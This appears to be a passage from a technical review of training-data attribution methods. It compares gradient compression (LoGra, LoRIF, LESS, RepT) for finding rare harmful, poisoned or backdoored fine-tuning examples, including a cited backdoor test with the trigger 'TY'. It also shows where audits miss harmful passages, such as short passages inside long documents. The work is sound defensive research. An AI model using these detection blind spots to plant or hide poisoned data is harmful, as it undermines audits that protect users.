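A layer's gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each token. Suppose a long document is ordinary except for one harmful passage. The ordinary tokens together contribute a rank-1 matrix of size 1, and the passage contributes a rank-1 matrix of size 0.3 whose inputs and output gradients are perpendicular to the ordinary ones. The layer gradient then has singular values 1 and 0.3. Rank-1 compression keeps the first component and drops the second, which holds only about 8% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) but is the harmful passage's entire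 contribution. A query that matches the passage perfectly has a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the original gradient and zero with the compressed one.

Rank 1 can lose a harmful passage, but this argument doesn't measure how often that happens. If the passage produces the largest part of the gradient, rank 1 instead keeps it and discards the ordinary text around it. In real documents, the passage's gradient also overlaps with that of the surrounding text, so the loss is usually partial. A passage that contributes little to the gradient in one layer may contribute a lot in another.

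An 8% loss is mild compared with what Li and colleagues measured on 1,000 examples per model. The ranges cover the two main types of layer, attention and MLP:

| Model | Energy kept by rank 1 | Energy kept by rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30–38% | 49–68% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 31–39% | 51–64% |
| Apertus-70B | 55–74% | 77–94% |

Keeping 30% of the energy gives the stored matrix a cosine of only about 0.55 with the original. The figures for Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, are better, but Li and colleagues do not attribute this to its size alone, because its architecture, data and projection sizes also differ.

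They nevertheless recommend a larger projection over a higher rank when storage is limited, and their retraining tests support this on average. With 4,096 numbers per layer, a pipeline can store a 64 × 64 projection in full or a 2,048 × 2,048 projection at rank 1. When two single-token examples have the same input activations, the larger projection cuts the noise in their similarity from about 0.125 to 0.022. But it can't recover a passage that rank 1 drops. Averaging over several random projections can't recover it either, because the passage is the weaker component in nearly all of them.

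Reddy and colleagues stored 64 numbers per layer, which are the rank-1 factors of a 32 × 32 projection, so their safety filter has the same weakness.

Splitting documents into shorter passages before computing gradients would help, because each passage then gets its own factors. With a 64 × 64 projection, an auditor could split a document into up to 31 passages and still use less space than one full matrix. For a single token, rank 1 loses nothing, since the gradient is already one outer product. Auditors can also leave the query unfactored. This takes little extra storage because there are few queries, and it avoids losing the contribution of a few harmful words in a long answer.

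### Earlier fitted projections

Choe and colleagues also tried fitting LoGra's two-sided projection to the data, replacing its two random matrices with the estimated strongest directions among a layer's inputs and among its output gradients. This beat random projection on two image datasets but did relatively poorly on GPT-2, so they used random matrices for their large language models. They suspect that their curvature estimate, designed for simpler networks, failed to find the strongest directions in GPT-2.

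They argue for fitted projection on theoretical grounds: damping already limits weak directions softly, so discarding them looks like a natural next step. They write a gradient's component along each curvature direction as a coefficient times √σ, and assume that the squared coefficient averages about 1 in every direction.

The ten harmful examples satisfy the assumption, but the argument fails for them. Each has a squared coefficient of 100,000 and every other example has zero, so the average over the million examples is 1. Damping keeps only about 1% of each harmful example's contribution, but that still leaves a score of 990. Discarding the direction reduces the score to zero.

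An older method keeps only the strongest curvature directions. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) uses Arnoldi iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by the curvature matrix (200 times in the paper's experiments) without building the matrix. The method extracts between 10 and 200 of the strongest directions from the results, projects each gradient onto them and divides by the eigenvalues. It has no equivalent of LoRIF's first term to cover the other directions, so a gradient that lies entirely outside the chosen ones scores zero.

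The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that Arnoldi, oddly, keeps the directions with the least weight in the influence score, because the largest eigenvalues of the curvature matrix become the smallest of its inverse. Schioppa and colleagues chose these directions because the variance caused by errors in the estimated curvature grows as 1/σ², so scores along directions with small eigenvalues are unreliable. They also tried keeping the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. On mislabelled digits, this gave a higher area under the precision-recall curve with 10 directions (0.919 against 0.840) and about the same with 100, but it took far more computation.

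With 10 numbers per example, Arnoldi scored higher than random projection at finding mismatched sentence pairs in translation data (0.478 against 0.313) but lower on the digits (0.840 against 0.877). The random version used no curvature correction, so these results don't isolate the effect of fitting. The corrupted examples were also common, at 6% and 20% of the data searched.

### Compressing the query instead

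In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied low-rank compression to the query gradients but not the training gradients. They multiplied each query gradient by the inverse of the damped curvature and stored the result for each layer as a rank-32 matrix. They then streamed through the training data, computing each full gradient once and comparing it with hundreds of stored queries. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, storing a rank-32 matrix takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

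The rank of an uncorrected query gradient cannot exceed the number of tokens in the query. The curvature correction removes that limit, but Grosse and colleagues found that a rank-32 approximation still caused negligible error in the scores of a 52-billion-parameter model. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) checked a similar approximation on a 124-million-parameter model, using 32 queries and 4,656 training examples. Scores from low-rank queries had an average correlation of 0.96 with the full scores, which leaves about 8% of the variance unexplained. That could change the order of examples with nearly equal scores.

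This approach handles rare examples much better than a fitted store of training gradients, partly because it truncates after the curvature correction. Suppose a query has a component of 0.05 along the harmful direction and nearly all the rest along the common pattern. Suppose also that the two directions are rank-1 matrices in the same layer, perpendicular to each other on both sides. A rank-1 truncation before the correction would keep the common part and lose the harmful one. The correction multiplies the harmful part by 990 and the common part by 9.9, giving sizes of about 50 and 10, so even a rank-1 truncation afterward would keep the harmful part.

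The method needs another pass over the training data for each new batch of queries, so it best suits a final check on a fixed list of behaviours.

### Adapters and proxy models

Developers often fine-tune a model with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. They freeze a weight matrix W and train two small matrices, B and A, whose product BA they add to W. Quirke and colleagues' Bergson library can collect gradients for the adapter alone, which reduces the number of gradient entries by orders of magnitude. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 parameters, 1/128 as many as W.

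If M is the gradient for the full matrix, the adapter's gradients are MAᵀ and BᵀM, up to a constant scale. They are projections of M onto directions that fine-tuning has shaped. If the developer trained only the adapter, this compression loses nothing relevant to that training, because no other weights moved. The adapter's gradients may still need a further sketch.

Quirke and colleagues also suggest training an adapter specifically to reduce the computing resources attribution needs, with a rank that fits the available budget. This works when the auditor controls the training. But if all of the deployed model's weights were trained, the scores come from a different model, and a harmful example might affect the two differently.

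In one test, they fine-tuned rank-32 adapters on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from a proxy dataset for hazardous biological knowledge, and used unrolled differentiation to attribute the model's biosecurity performance to the training data. Retraining without the 10% of tokens ranked most influential raised the evaluation loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The adapter gradients clearly carried a safety-relevant signal, but the relevant data was abundant.

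A proxy model goes further by replacing the large model with a smaller one for computing gradients. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) build a proxy, IProX, from the large model's own weights in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*. They first show why ordinary SVD is a poor way to do this. On a small four-layer network, mildly truncating the weights left the loss almost unchanged, but the ranking of training examples by influence deteriorated much faster.

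IProX therefore rescales each weight matrix before truncating it, so that errors count more where inputs are typically large and where the loss is most sensitive. It then undoes the rescaling and trains the proxy to match the large model's gradients and outputs. A 1.5-billion-parameter proxy worked better than a ready-made 1.7-billion-parameter model for choosing fine-tuning data for a 4-billion-parameter model.

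The frequency of harmful examples matters here too, because the theoretical guarantee bounds the average change in influence and the rescaling depends on a small random sample of examples. If ten of a million examples are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. An auditor could add known harmful examples to the sample, but that would help only with the kinds of harm the auditor already knows about.

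## Accuracy lost to compression in retraining tests

Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, measured how much less accurate attribution becomes as sketches shrink. They used GPT-2 small and 232,585 Wikipedia passages. For each of 100 random halves of the data, they trained five models and averaged their outputs to reduce training noise. They computed the LDS for 487 queries.

| Method | Numbers per example (whole model) | Storage (GiB) | Time for 487 queries | LDS |
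|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 83,000 | 36 | 16 seconds | 0.137 |
| LoGra | 332,000 | 144 | 56 seconds | 0.214 |
| LoGra | 1.3 million | 575 | 211 seconds | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, gradients not factored | 5.3 million | 2,298 | 26 minutes | 0.388 |
| EK-FAC | uncompressed | 2 (curvature only) | 20 hours | 0.394 |

The uncertainty in each LDS is about 0.01. Each fourfold increase in sketch size raises the LDS by 0.08 to 0.10, with no clear sign of levelling off. The smallest sketch in the table is 20 times as long as a 4,096-number sketch of the whole model, yet its LDS is about a third of EK-FAC's.

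EK-FAC relies on factored curvature matrices, which the sketches don't use, so its score is not an upper limit. Uncompressed gradients with a better curvature estimate might score higher than both methods. The small gap between 0.388 and 0.394 therefore doesn't prove that a sketch of 5.3 million numbers loses no accuracy.

Most of the benefit of a large sketch seems to come from the curvature correction. When Li and colleagues used 1.3 million numbers per example but ranked by plain dot product, the LDS was only 0.058, compared with 0.312 with the correction. A random projection of that length estimates dot products very accurately, so noise can't explain the low score. A longer sketch also records more of the directions that the correction needs.

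### What LoRIF's two approximations cost

Li and colleagues tested LoRIF's low-rank gradients and its truncated curvature separately:

| Projected numbers per example | Rank stored (c) | Curvature directions (r) | Storage (GiB) | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 million | full | 16,384 | 2,298 | 0.388 |
| 5.3 million | 32 | 16,384 | 511 | 0.343 |
| 5.3 million | 16 | 16,384 | 256 | 0.306 |
| 5.3 million | full | 4,096 | 2,298 | 0.353 |
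| 5.3 million | 1 | 4,096 | 17 | 0.207 |
| 332,000 | full | 2,048 | 144 | 0.208 |
| 332,000 | 1 | 2,048 | 4 | 0.139 |

Storing only rank 1 lowers the LDS by 41% with the larger projection and 33% with the smaller one. Truncating the curvature reduces it much less. With the smaller projection, keeping 2,048 directions gives an LDS of 0.208, compared with 0.214 for LoGra with every direction, and the difference is within the uncertainty.

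Rank 1 is still a good use of limited disk space by this measure. At 17 GiB, LoRIF roughly matches LoGra at 144 GiB, and at 4 GiB it matches LoGra at 36 GiB. It also beats FactGraSS, the masking method, at equal storage, scoring 0.207 against 0.097 at 17 GiB and 0.139 against 0.053 at 4 GiB. These scores don't show whether the 33% to 41% loss falls evenly on all training examples or mostly on a few kinds, such as long documents with a short harmful passage.

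### Results at 7 and 70 billion parameters

The LDS in this test required training 500 models, and *DATE-LM* notes that retraining on this scale is infeasible for larger language models. For OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, Li and colleagues instead used a version of the tail-patch score. They trained the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked examples together (8 for OLMo and 48 for Apertus) and measured the rise in the probability of the query's text.

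| Model | Method | Storage (GiB) | Time for 1,000 queries (seconds) | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Dot product | 1,639 | 781 | 0.411 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 1,639 | 782 | 0.546 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, same projection as LoGra | 81 | 36 | 0.495 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, projection 64 times larger | 647 | 470 | 0.986 |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 1,815 | 1,088 | 0.177 |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, projection 4 times larger | 334 | 223 | 0.262 |
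| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, projection 64 times larger | 1,335 | 844 | 0.391 |

Scores for the two models aren't comparable because the learning rate and the number of examples differ. Within each model, larger projections clearly improve the scores. Li and colleagues ran no uncompressed method at these sizes, so the total loss from compression is unknown.

On OLMo, storing the projected gradient at rank 1 instead of in full lowered the score by about 9%, which is within the uncertainty. This test covers only the top eight examples, and rank-1 compression may preserve strong matches better than weak ones.

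The larger projections also returned fewer irrelevant examples. When a language model judged the top result for each of 1,000 queries, it rated 18% of LoRIF's results on OLMo completely irrelevant, compared with 32% of LoGra's. On Apertus, the figures were 16% and 41%. Relevance differs from influence, however. Matching examples by the model's internal representations gave more relevant results on OLMo than LoGra did, but its tail-patch score was only 0.144.

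### Removing individual examples

Li and colleagues also tested how well LoRIF and LoGra predict the leave-one-out effect. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 1,024 passages, then retrained it 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen passage. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, which produced 2,550 models in total. The mean rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra, and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

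This was an easy test for compression. The training gradients span at most 1,024 directions per layer, and LoGra's sketch of even the smallest layer had 9,216 numbers, so the projection could keep all the directions distinct. It can no longer keep them all distinct with 232,585 passages.

In a second test, they ranked the full dataset for ten queries, removed the top-ranked passages and retrained. Removing the top 128 raised the query's perplexity by 0.87 with LoRIF's ranking and 0.90 with LoGra's, a difference well within the uncertainty. LoRIF's advantage was statistically clear only when they removed the top 25%. LoRIF had a higher LDS in this configuration (0.343 against 0.312), but its shortlist was not detectably better. Ten queries are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

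### How much accuracy is missing without compression

In their 50-query test of Bergson, on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, Quirke and colleagues tested SOURCE and TrackStar as well as unrolled differentiation (MAGIC) and uncompressed influence functions (EK-FAC):

| Method | Part of the training run used | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 ± 0.039 |
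| EK-FAC | Final model | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | Final model | 0.184 ± 0.015 |

TrackStar kept 1,024 numbers per layer, or about 49,000 for the 48 weight matrices in GPT-2's transformer blocks.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) is an unrolled differentiation method. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and treats the final loss on the query as a function of those weights. Setting a weight to 0 removes the example. It then works backwards through the training steps, using the chain rule to find how a small change in each weight at each step would have changed the final loss. Adding up an example's contributions over all steps gives the exact derivative of the loss with respect to that example's weight. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their derivatives.

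The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model and must be repeated for each query, so a thousand queries would take as much compute as several thousand training runs. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, so it sometimes has to be modified. The derivative describes small changes best, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that accuracy declined as they removed more of the data, from 1% to 20%.

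SOURCE is a cheaper approximation. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide training into a few segments and treat the gradients and curvature as constant within each. Along a direction with curvature σ, K steps of gradient descent at learning rate η then give a training gradient the weight

(1 − (1 − ησ)^K)/σ

After many steps, this value approaches 1/σ, the undamped influence formula. When σ is close to zero, it is only about ηK, because training ends before the parameters move far in that direction. A short training run therefore acts like damping. Because SOURCE treats each segment separately, it can handle a model trained on one dataset and then another. Ordinary influence functions assume that the final parameters are optimal for all the data, which may be false if the model has partly forgotten examples from an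 early stage.

### Why the gaps do not measure compression alone

TrackStar scores 0.073 below EK-FAC, more than the uncertainty can explain, but the two methods differ in more than compression. TrackStar estimates curvature from sketches instead of using EK-FAC's factored matrices. It also rescales each parameter's gradient and scales every example's gradient to length 1. The LDS adds up scores, so discarding gradient length could lower the LDS even without compression.

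Li and colleagues' results show that these other differences matter. They tested TrackStar and LoGra with sketches of equal size:

| Numbers per example (whole model) | TrackStar: LDS | LoGra: LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 83,000 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| 332,000 | 0.180 | 0.214 |
| 1.3 million | 0.262 | 0.312 |

TrackStar scores 0.050 below LoGra at the largest size, and sketch size can't be the reason. Measuring the effect of compression alone in Bergson's comparison would require rerunning TrackStar with full gradients and no other changes.

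The amount of training data probably matters too. TrackStar kept 72% of EK-FAC's LDS in Bergson's test but 34% in Li and colleagues' test with sketches of 83,000 numbers. For the Bergson test, Quirke and colleagues followed Ilyas and Engstrom's setup, which has 4,608 training passages, about a fiftieth as many as in Li and colleagues' test. Fewer passages span fewer directions, so a short sketch can represent more of the curvature. If this explains the difference, results from small fine-tuning datasets understate how much accuracy would be lost to compression on a large one.

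The gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC is 0.726, ten times as large as the gap between TrackStar and EK-FAC. TrackStar and EK-FAC share most of their weaknesses. Both use only the final model, assume that training has converged and approximate the curvature, while MAGIC does none of these.

The test also favours MAGIC because the retrained models repeat the original run's random choices, such as data order, so some effects of removing an example are specific to that run. MAGIC follows the run step by step and can predict those effects, whereas EK-FAC and SOURCE estimate the average effect over possible runs. If run-specific effects made up half the variance in the query's loss, a perfect predictor of the average effect would have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71. Those effects would have to make up more than 90% of the variance to explain EK-FAC's score by themselves. SOURCE has the same disadvantage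 but scores 0.387, so at least part of EK-FAC's shortfall comes from its own approximations.

### Why a longer sketch can score worse

*TRAK* (2023) found that the LDS could fall as the sketch grew longer, but left the reason open. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) answered the question by varying the sketch size and the damping together. Sketches of 8,192 numbers did poorly with little or no damping, but with well-tuned damping, longer sketches gave a better LDS. This supports the idea that short sketches had done well partly because they themselves add damping.

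The curvature matrix gets closer to having no inverse as the sketch length m increases. Suppose 5,000 training gradients are spread evenly in all directions and the average curvature after projection is 1. When m is below 5,000, the smallest eigenvalue of the sketched curvature is about (1 − √(m/5,000))², according to random-matrix theory.

| Sketch size m | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest weight, no damping | Largest weight, λ = 0.1 |
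|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.009 | 111 | 9.2 |
| 8,192 | 0 | no inverse | 10 |

Without damping, a few weak directions can dominate the scores at m = 4,096. A modest damping value λ prevents this while preserving the extra information from the longer sketch.

Tuning λ by LDS takes many retrained models, so Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a rule that needs none. For each query they compute

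ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃), where tₖ = q·(F + λI)⁻ᵏFq

The number ξ lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 under strong damping, when the inverse gives nearly equal weight to every direction the query uses. The damping strength λ is chosen so that ξ averages 0.5 over a set of test queries. Across six combinations of data, model and sketch size, this λ generally gave a much better LDS than no damping, and it was often close to the best value.

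The theory behind the rule for choosing λ assumes that queries resemble the training data, but a query about a rare harm may not. The rule is also designed to give a high LDS, which rare examples hardly affect. An auditor can reasonably start with the λ it gives, but that value may not suit a query about a rare harm.

Damping also complicates the comparison of LoGra's sketch sizes. Li and colleagues set the damping term λ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. A longer sketch spreads about the same total energy over more directions, so the average falls. From the 36 GiB sketch to the 575 GiB sketch, the number of directions rises sixteenfold and λ falls by about the same factor. The rise in LDS from 0.137 to 0.312 therefore reflects both a longer sketch and weaker damping. Tuning λ separately at each size could make the loss from compression look smaller or larger.

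### What an average LDS conceals

If one of Bergson's 50 queries concerned a rare harm and compression reduced its correlation from 0.3 to 0, the average LDS would fall by 0.3/50, or 0.006. That is less than the reported uncertainty of 0.015 for EK-FAC and TrackStar. It would take three such drops among the 50 queries to lower the average by more than 0.015. With Li and colleagues' 487 queries, one such drop would lower the average by only 0.0006.

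Large differences between queries do occur in practice. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation MAGIC needs by running it on combinations of queries and then estimating each query's scores separately. This compresses the set of queries, not the training gradients, but it raises the same problem of strong signals crowding out weak ones. One of their methods, MAGE, chooses combinations that capture the strongest query gradients. Another, SPELL, is designed to give every query equal importance.

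They tested both on an image classifier with 1,000 queries and 500 runs, half as many as exact MAGIC would need. They grouped the queries by the overall size of their influence scores:

| Queries | MAGE: LDS | SPELL: LDS | Exact MAGIC: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the smallest scores | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Second quarter | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Third quarter | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Quarter with the largest scores | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

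MAGE's average of 0.64 is not typical of any of the four groups. Its error over the whole table of scores was only 0.45%, because the top quarter of queries accounted for 99% of the total energy. When Chen, Golubovic and colleagues gave every query equal weight, the average error was 45%. Exact MAGIC scored 0.88 even on the weakest quarter, so those queries were predictable, and the approximation lost the information needed to predict them.

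Reporting the LDS for each query separately would reveal failures like these, but even a single query's LDS can change very little when a sketch loses the scores of a few training examples. Suppose a million ordinary examples have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ten harmful examples each have a score of 32. Across random halves of the data, the ten harmful examples contribute only about 1% of the variance in the predicted output. If a sketch set their scores to zero and left the rest unchanged, its predictions would still correlate at 0.995 with those from the exact scores. An LDS of 0.300 would typically fall no lower than about 0.298.

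## Finding rare harmful training examples

Researchers can test detection more directly than with the LDS by mixing known harmful examples into ordinary training data, fine-tuning a model on the mixture and checking where each attribution method ranks the harmful ones. The results depend heavily on how rare those examples are.

### How rarity changes precision

Suppose ten examples in a million are harmful, and a detector flags all ten along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. The detector then raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 10 of the roughly 1,010 flagged examples are harmful, a precision of about 1%. If it misses any of the ten, its precision is lower. Reaching 50% precision while catching all ten would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000.

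A precision of 1% is good enough for some purposes. A reviewer who spends a minute on each of the 1,010 flagged examples would finish in 17 hours, whereas reading the whole dataset would take about eight working years. A developer could also delete all the flagged examples and lose only 0.1% of the harmless data. Low precision is a bigger problem when an auditor has to name the examples that caused a behaviour.

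Published tests use much larger shares of harmful data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted 250 harmful examples in a dataset of 5,000. *DATE-LM* adds between 66 and 97 unsafe examples to 10,000 ordinary conversations. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, searched for 65 or 97 unsafe examples among about 41,800. (They put the share below 0.025%, but these counts give about 0.2%.) The detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would look very different on these datasets:

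| Harmful examples | Share of the data | Precision if the detector finds them all |
|---|---|---|
| 250 in 5,000 | 5% | 98% |
| 66 in 10,066 | 0.7% | 87% |
| 65 in 41,800 | 0.16% | 61% |
| 10 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

None of the three studies tested a gradient method at more than one sketch size, so they cannot isolate the effect of compression. Their datasets are also too small for projection noise to matter much. With sketches of 8,192 numbers, one or two out of 10,000 unrelated examples would typically outscore a true match with a cosine of 0.04, compared with about 150 out of a million.

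Even if none of 10,000 harmless examples ranks above a harmful one, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. In a million examples, that would mean up to 300 false alarms.

### Short responses have long gradients

Li, Zhao and colleagues used low-rank adapters to fine-tune three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training data contained 4,750 ordinary instructions with answers and 250 harmful requests with compliant answers. For each harmful query, they ranked the training examples using several gradient methods and their own method, representation gradient tracing (RepT).

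RepT represents each example by one layer's internal state and the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's state, rather than by parameter gradients. It usually picks the layer whose state differs most from that of the layer before. The state is taken at the last token of the prompt and summarises the prompt. The gradient is taken at the first token of the response and describes how the state would have to change to begin that response. RepT joins the two vectors and compares examples by cosine similarity.

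The strongest gradient method in this test was LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024 for choosing fine-tuning data. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each training example for the adapter's parameters.
2. Rescale each gradient as the Adam optimiser would.
3. Project it to 8,192 numbers for the whole model.
4. Rank the examples by their cosine with the query's projected gradient.

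For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this reduces each adapter gradient from 8 megabytes to 32 kilobytes. TracIn, the main uncompressed baseline, ranks by dot product. RapidIn shuffles the gradient's entries and projects them to 65,536 numbers. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where chance is about 0.05:

| Method | Compression | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
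| TracIn | none | 0.117 | 0.261 | 0.172 |
| TracIn, gradients normalised | none | 0.332 | 0.561 | 0.592 |
| LoGra | two-sided projection | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| RapidIn | 65,536 numbers | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| LESS | 8,192 numbers | 0.591 | 0.728 | 0.642 |
| RepT | no parameter gradients | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

More than 90% of the ten examples LESS ranked highest were harmful. But only 24% to 29% of its top 250 were, so they included at most 73 of the 250 harmful examples.

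Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results of most gradient methods to response length. An example's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, which partly cancel, so shorter responses tend to have larger gradients. If the token gradients were equally large and pointed in unrelated directions, the size of their average over T tokens would shrink as 1/√T. A four-token reply would then have a gradient ten times as large as that of a 400-token answer. A harmless four-token reply with a cosine of 0.05 would therefore rank above a harmful 400-token answer with a cosine of 0.4 when ranked by dot product.

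This failure exists before any compression. TracIn keeps the whole adapter gradient and still does badly, and normalising the gradients at least doubles its score. A random projection to 8,192 numbers preserves a gradient's length to within about 1%, so a sketch reproduces the length bias almost exactly. Ranking by cosine removes this bias, which is probably the main reason LESS scores three to five times as high as plain TracIn despite its compression.

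Length bias can also help detection. In another test, Li, Zhao and colleagues planted 100 false answers that replaced silver with sodium among 900 ordinary examples. Plain TracIn scored between 0.550 and 0.702, and normalising its gradients lowered its scores. LESS scored between 0.250 and 0.330. The false answers were short, so a bias towards short responses would have favoured them.

Response length does not explain everything. In a backdoor test, 5% of 5,000 prompts began with the trigger "TY", and the responses to them contained insults. LESS scored between 0.048 and 0.113, close to chance, even though it uses cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length. RepT scored 1.000 on all three models. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure of gradient methods to the close similarity between clean and poisoned examples. But they did not test LESS on uncompressed gradients, so they could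 not tell whether its sketch had lost a difference that the full gradient contained.

RapidIn's results are harder to explain. It performed at chance on both harmful and backdoor examples, even though its sketches are eight times as long as those of LESS and a dense projection to 65,536 numbers adds noise of only 0.004 to a cosine. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that shuffling disrupts positional information, but shuffling every gradient in the same way leaves all dot products unchanged. The results therefore suggest that different examples were shuffled differently, or that the pipeline had some other fault.

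They also compared precision at 100 across model sizes and types of fine-tuning:

| Method | 7B, adapter | 70B, adapter | 7B, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, gradients normalised | 0.683 | 0.283 | out of memory |
| LESS | 0.851 | 0.380 | 0.283 |
| RepT | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

LESS and uncompressed TracIn each lost more than half their precision between the 7B and 70B models. Since the uncompressed method fell just as steeply, most of the loss at 70B probably comes from the gradients themselves. Full fine-tuning has no uncompressed result, so the loss there could come from either the gradients or the compression. In that setting, RepT took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 for LESS.

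RepT's scores were near-perfect because the harmful requests differed clearly from ordinary instructions and nothing in the harmless data closely resembled them. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high when they projected RepT's vectors to 2,048 numbers, but this result does not carry over to parameter gradients, which are much longer and spread their signal more thinly.

### Detection with and without safe lookalikes

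*DATE-LM* comes closest to comparing compressed and uncompressed gradients on the same harmful examples. It mixes 10,000 ordinary conversations with unsafe ones from ToxicChat (97 examples), XSTest-response (66) or JailbreakBench (70). Another version also adds 66 to 121 safe lookalikes, such as harmful requests that the assistant refuses. Each method averages its scores over 10 to 30 held-out unsafe examples used as queries.

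Each cell shows the area under the precision-recall curve, first without the lookalikes and then with them. Both numbers are averages over the three sources, and chance performance is below 0.01.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed gradients, dot product | 0.522 / 0.326 | 0.550 / 0.302 | 0.371 / 0.234 |
| Uncompressed gradients, cosine | 0.584 / 0.466 | 0.686 / 0.510 | 0.567 / 0.442 |
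| LESS (8,192 numbers) | 0.704 / 0.515 | 0.695 / 0.481 | 0.627 / 0.372 |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.672 / 0.498 | 0.759 / 0.597 | 0.989 / 0.585 |

LESS beats the cosine of uncompressed gradients on all three models when there are no lookalikes, so sketches of 8,192 numbers keep enough information to be useful at this scale. With lookalikes, LESS does worse than the uncompressed cosine on the two Llama models. The comparison does not isolate the effect of compression, because LESS also rescales gradients as Adam would. That rescaling could offset harm from the projection, or it could itself make the results worse.

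The largest gap is on JailbreakBench with lookalikes, where LESS scores 0.114 on the 8-billion-parameter model and uncompressed cosine scores 0.401. LESS is slightly ahead on this task on the two smaller models. Projecting to 8,192 numbers adds the same noise to a cosine whatever the model's size, so projection alone probably doesn't explain the gap unless the true cosines are much smaller in the larger model.

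Scores differ greatly between sources, which the averages don't show. In the tests without lookalikes on the two smaller models, every gradient method scores at least 0.999 on JailbreakBench but no more than 0.388 on ToxicChat. JailbreakBench's examples are highly regular in structure, which probably makes them easy to find. An audit for varied, naturally occurring harm would be more like the ToxicChat test.

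The lookalikes also lower the near-perfect score for similarity of internal states, from 0.989 to 0.585 on the largest model, while WildGuard, a classifier that judges text by its content, drops only from 0.827 to 0.817. RepT relies partly on the same internal states, and Li, Zhao and colleagues tested it without such lookalikes. Its gradient component may protect it somewhat, since a refusal and a compliant answer usually begin differently.

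Detecting harmful examples well does not always make the retrained model safer. *DATE-LM* removes each method's top 30 examples, retrains the model, and measures how often GPT-4o gives the new model's answers the worst safety rating. LESS has the lowest rate of four filters in all nine combinations of three models and three sources. On XSTest-response with the 8-billion-parameter model, WildGuard is much better than LESS at identifying the unsafe examples, but it leaves the rate at 86%, while LESS lowers it from 86% to 72%.

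LESS may be finding the examples that affect the model most, but some of these differences are probably noise. On ToxicChat, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the worst-rated answers 22.7% of the time after filtering with LESS. A model trained without any of the unsafe examples did so 32.0% of the time. Removing 30 flagged examples is unlikely to be more effective than removing all 97 unsafe ones, so differences of several points may reflect variation between training runs.

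### Harmless words in the query

*DATE-LM* finds that the search for harmful training examples can fail completely when the query is the model's own harmful answer, which is the query an auditor who had just seen that answer would naturally use. Its main results use reference answers from the unsafe datasets. With Pythia-1B's own unsafe answers instead, the score on JailbreakBench falls from 1.000 to 0.003 for uncompressed cosine and from 1.000 to 0.002 for LESS, both no better than chance. Compression cannot be the main cause, because the uncompressed method fails just as badly.

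Pan and colleagues found the same weakness in DABUF, their method for filtering unsafe training data. They tested it on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, always with sketches of 8,192 numbers. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share two authors and *DATE-LM* follows DABUF's test design.

The later version of the DABUF paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, traces the problem to neutral words obscuring the few harmful ones. It proposes reducing the neutral words' effect in both the training examples and the unsafe targets. With this change, attribution outperformed the leading alternatives, mostly moderation classifiers, at filtering jailbreaks and detecting gender bias.

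Neutral words weaken the signal before compression and increase the sketch size an audit needs. Suppose two unsafe texts each have 200 tokens, ten of which are harmful. Suppose also that all token gradients have equal length, that those of the harmful tokens match across the two texts, and that the rest are unrelated. The harmful tokens then account for 5% of each text's squared gradient length, so the cosine between the two gradients is only 0.05.

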